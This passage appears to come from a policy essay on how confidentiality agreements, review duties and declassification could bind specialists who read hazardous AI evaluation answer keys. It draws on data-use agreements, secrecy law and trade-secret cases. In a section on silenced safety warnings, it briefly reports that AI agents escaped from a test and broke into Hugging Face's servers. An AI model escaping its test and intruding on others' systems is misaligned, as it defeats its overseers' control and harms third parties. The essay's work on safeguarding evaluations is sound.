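UK Biobank's *Closing your project* sets out the steps in more detail. The researcher goes through a list of places where she might have kept data, including servers, email, cloud storage, phones and memory sticks, and says whether each held UK Biobank data and, if so, how she wiped it. The instructions include overwriting disks and shredding or burning removable media. She then certifies that she has destroyed all the data and backups.

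ICPSR asks for a notarised affidavit that the data have been destroyed, according to its *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022). A researcher in its virtual enclave should have no data files to destroy, because the files never left ICPSR's servers, so closing her project mostly means ending her access.

### Rewriting a data use agreement

Only some of the promises in the Data Use Certification Agreement that NIH has used since January 2025 could protect hazardous content.

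| What NIH's users accept | Effect on a knowledge hazard | Version for the two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| They will "destroy all copies, versions, and Data Derivatives" | None on what a reader remembers | Leave all notes in the supervised room |
| They will "make no attempt to identify or contact" participants | None, because the answers describe nobody | Drop it |
| They will use the data "solely in connection with the approved research project" | Useful if it covers knowledge as well as files | Use what you learn only to check the package |
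| They agree "not to distribute controlled-access data" to outsiders | Useful if it covers speech | Tell no outsider what you read, in any words |
| They will report a data breach within 24 hours | Useful | Also report anyone who asks about the content |
| They may develop commercial products from "the knowledge gained" | Harmful | Reverse it |

The NIH agreement also ends at the wrong time for hazardous content. An institution may keep an encrypted copy of the data to support its published results, and parts of the agreement then stay in force "until the data is destroyed." That makes sense for a file, but it would release specialists from their duties once they destroyed their notes, even though they might still remember the hazardous content.

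ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement for Restricted Data in the Virtual Data Enclave* is a better model. It restricts what analysts can do with something they know, since they may not use an identity they discover, and their obligations continue after the agreement ends.

Penalties need to change too. Under NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct*, someone who breaks the rules may lose access to the data, but that won't deter a specialist who has finished reading. ICPSR can also report violators to their ethics committees and funders, or seek a court order. Jang and colleagues cite research suggesting that many data users worry more about losing access, funding and their colleagues' respect than about legal penalties. A specialist's reputation may therefore be the best deterrent, provided violations are discovered.

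### Secrecy for life

Under the 2013 version of the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, Americans who receive classified information agree never to divulge it without authorisation. This duty lasts until the government releases them in writing, and it covers spoken information as well as documents. Anyone who breaks it can lose a job or a security clearance and may face prosecution.

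The form also includes a debriefing statement in which people whose access is ending promise to tell the FBI if an unauthorised person tries to get classified information from them. The specialists could similarly promise to report such attempts to the neutral person who settles disputes over the package. An honest specialist under pressure would then know whom to call, and the developer might learn of an attempt before it succeeded.

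The agreement deters leaks, though a duty of secrecy didn't stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. It also doesn't detect leaks. Investigators usually have to wait until the secret turns up somewhere, then work out who passed it on.

CIA staff also make a promise that is easier to enforce, which is to submit their writing for prepublication review. When Frank Snepp joined the agency in 1968, he agreed to publish nothing about it without approval, even after he left. He later published a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled that he had broken his agreement and awarded the government his profits from the book, for which he had already received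 about $60,000 in advances.

Two of the court's reasons also apply to evaluations. A former agent who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its broader knowledge, would have recognised as harmful. If the government had to sue over the secrets themselves, it might have to disclose more of them in court, so it is much safer to prove that someone never submitted a manuscript.

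Three justices dissented. They argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets, that the book revealed none, and that no law authorised the government to take the profits.

A narrower form of prepublication review could work for the specialists. Anyone with the review records could check whether a specialist had submitted a paper she published, though a private conversation would leave no publication to check. But a biologist can't reasonably submit everything she writes about her field for the rest of her life. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that the government's review system began with a small number of officials and now restricts the speech of millions.

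The specialists should therefore need to submit writing for review only if it draws on the evaluation or discusses the same dangerous questions. Each could review the other's drafts, since both have already read the answers, and the neutral person could settle disagreements. The developer might not be able to claim a specialist's profits as the CIA did, because the court in that case relied partly on the agency's legal duty to protect intelligence sources.

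### What people may take to their next job

By contrast, some commercial agreements let people use what they remember. When technology companies share secrets while discussing a deal, they sometimes include a residuals clause in their agreement, which lets each side's staff use ideas they remember without going back to the documents. The clause usually excludes anything they memorised on purpose, and it gives them no rights to patents or copyrights.

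A residuals clause prevents lawsuits over information that people remember without having deliberately memorised it. Large companies like these clauses because their engineers hear many firms' ideas and can't always say where one came from. A breach is hard to notice, and to prove one, the company that shared the information would have to show that someone had copied a document or deliberately memorised it.

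For a hazardous evaluation, the clause would permit the biologist to use the dangerous answers. A university or consulting firm might include such a clause in its standard agreement, so the developer should check for it and remove it.

The biologist still needs to use what she knew before she read the answer key. If she answers the thirty questions before reading it, her answers become a dated record of that knowledge. The developer could keep a sealed copy in the supervised room in case anyone later accuses her of using something from the key.

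Courts can sometimes enforce trade-secret law before anyone has misused a secret. William Redmond, a manager at PepsiCo, left to work on Gatorade for its rival Quaker. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not promised to stay away from competitors. PepsiCo argued that he would inevitably rely on its secret plans in his new job. In *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld an order that kept him out of that job for six months. PepsiCo didn't have to prove that he had misused anything (Seyfarth, *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled*, 2005).

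This argument, known as inevitable disclosure, is attractive for hazardous content because nobody has to detect a leak, only a new job, which is usually easy to notice. But six months may be long enough for a marketing plan to go out of date and far too short for a biological hazard. A 20-year ban on working in her own field would be absurd, and monitoring her jobs wouldn't reveal that an attacker was paying her.

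The inevitable disclosure doctrine is also weaker in practice than the PepsiCo case suggests. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says people have used it less than expected, and courts in California, where several leading AI developers are headquartered, have rejected it. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis* points out that an employee's general knowledge isn't a trade secret in any case.

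Asking for notice would be more reasonable. ICPSR asks researchers for six weeks' notice, where possible, before they change institutions. A specialist could likewise tell the neutral person before taking a job closely related to the dangerous answers, and the two could agree on which projects the specialist should avoid.

### Keeping readers away from builders

A clean-room team separates the people who know a secret from the people who must work without it, so it doesn't depend on anyone forgetting the secret. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies wanted to make software that did the same job as the basic code in IBM's personal computer, without copying it. One group of engineers studied IBM's code and described what it did. Programmers who had never seen the code then wrote a new version from the description.

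This prevents accidental copying, because the programmers have nothing to remember. A breach might show up in the records of who had seen the code or in passages that matched the original too closely.

The example package already separates the two specialists from the six team members, and the developer could extend this separation to later work. While the test remains in use, the specialists shouldn't write AI training data on the same subject, because they might accidentally teach a model the answers. Their employers could check for this in project records, but the separation wouldn't prevent the specialists from telling an outsider what they know.

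### When telling someone counts as an export

American export rules treat some conversations as exports. If an engineer in Ohio explains controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague who is in the country on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, and their employer may need a licence first. Letting the colleague read documents about the technology can also count as an export.

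The rules aim to stop foreign governments from acquiring sensitive technology through people. Officials can learn of a breach from audits, visa paperwork or colleagues. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of offences that included giving graduate students from China and Iran access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence.

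If the dangerous answers count as controlled technology, export controls apply whatever the specialists have signed, so the developer should get legal advice before the university nominates anyone. These controls restrict access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse an answer. They could exclude the best specialist because of her passport, and they wouldn't stop an American from sharing an answer with another American.

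### When silence hides a danger

A specialist may conclude that the developer has released an unsafe model but keep quiet because she fears that any warning would break her agreement. Lifelong duties make this worse because she could face a lawsuit many years later.

Such duties can become part of a dispute over safety, as they did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

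The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

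The letter also says that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, and nothing suggests that it was hazardous evaluation content. But "sensitive information" is too vague for an evaluation agreement, which should list exactly what the specialists must keep secret so that they can speak freely about everything else.

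They should also have a protected way to report danger. The US government's secrecy form preserves people's existing rights to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress or an inspector general. A 2025 California law protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It may not cover an outside specialist paid by a university, so her agreement should give her the same protection. She shouldn't need the developer's permission or a prepublication review before contacting a regulator.

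Most warnings, like the specialists' published verdict, can leave out the dangerous details. If a specialist needs the answers themselves to prove her point, she can show them to a regulator with cleared staff and a secure place to read them. Because the regulator may ignore her, she should remain free to publish her general verdict.

### When the duties should end

A duty of secrecy should end when it no longer protects anyone. Snepp's exit agreement covered only information that the CIA had not made public, so a leak by someone else wouldn't have released him. That rule lets the agency alone decide when the duty ends. A developer with the same control could stop a specialist from discussing information that is already in textbooks.

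Someone whose access has ended should stay silent about what they saw for as long as speaking would help an attacker. They can add little to a dangerous answer that appears in a standard textbook. But if the answer appears on an obscure forum among a dozen wrong ones, confirming it could help an attacker a lot, so they should neither confirm nor deny it. For a software flaw, the duty can end once most users have installed the fix.

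The specialists' agreement should provide for declassification, as the IBBIS scheme does. Every two years, the developer should explain in writing why each item is still dangerous, and the neutral person should decide whether to declassify it after consulting the specialists. If the developer doesn't reply, the neutral person should still decide, because an answer key can remain dangerous after its developer goes bankrupt.

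The duty to keep trade secrets confidential needs a separate end date. Otherwise, the developer could use a lifelong confidentiality duty covering thirty answers to hide its testing methods as well.

| Duty | When it should end |
|---|---|
| Keep the dangerous answers, transcripts and parts of the threat model secret, and use them only for the check | Item by item, when speaking about one would no longer help an attacker |
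| Report anyone who asks about a dangerous item | When the secrecy duty for that item ends |
| Submit drafts about the same dangerous questions | When the secrecy duty for those questions ends |
| Avoid writing training data on the same subject | When the developer retires the test and the secrecy duty has ended |
| Keep the developer's trade secrets | After a fixed period, such as two years |

The six members of the university team can finish their part of the project much as they would in a privacy enclave. They should return their notes, give up their accounts and keep the unmarked questions private until the developer retires the test. After that, they can discuss those questions with anyone.
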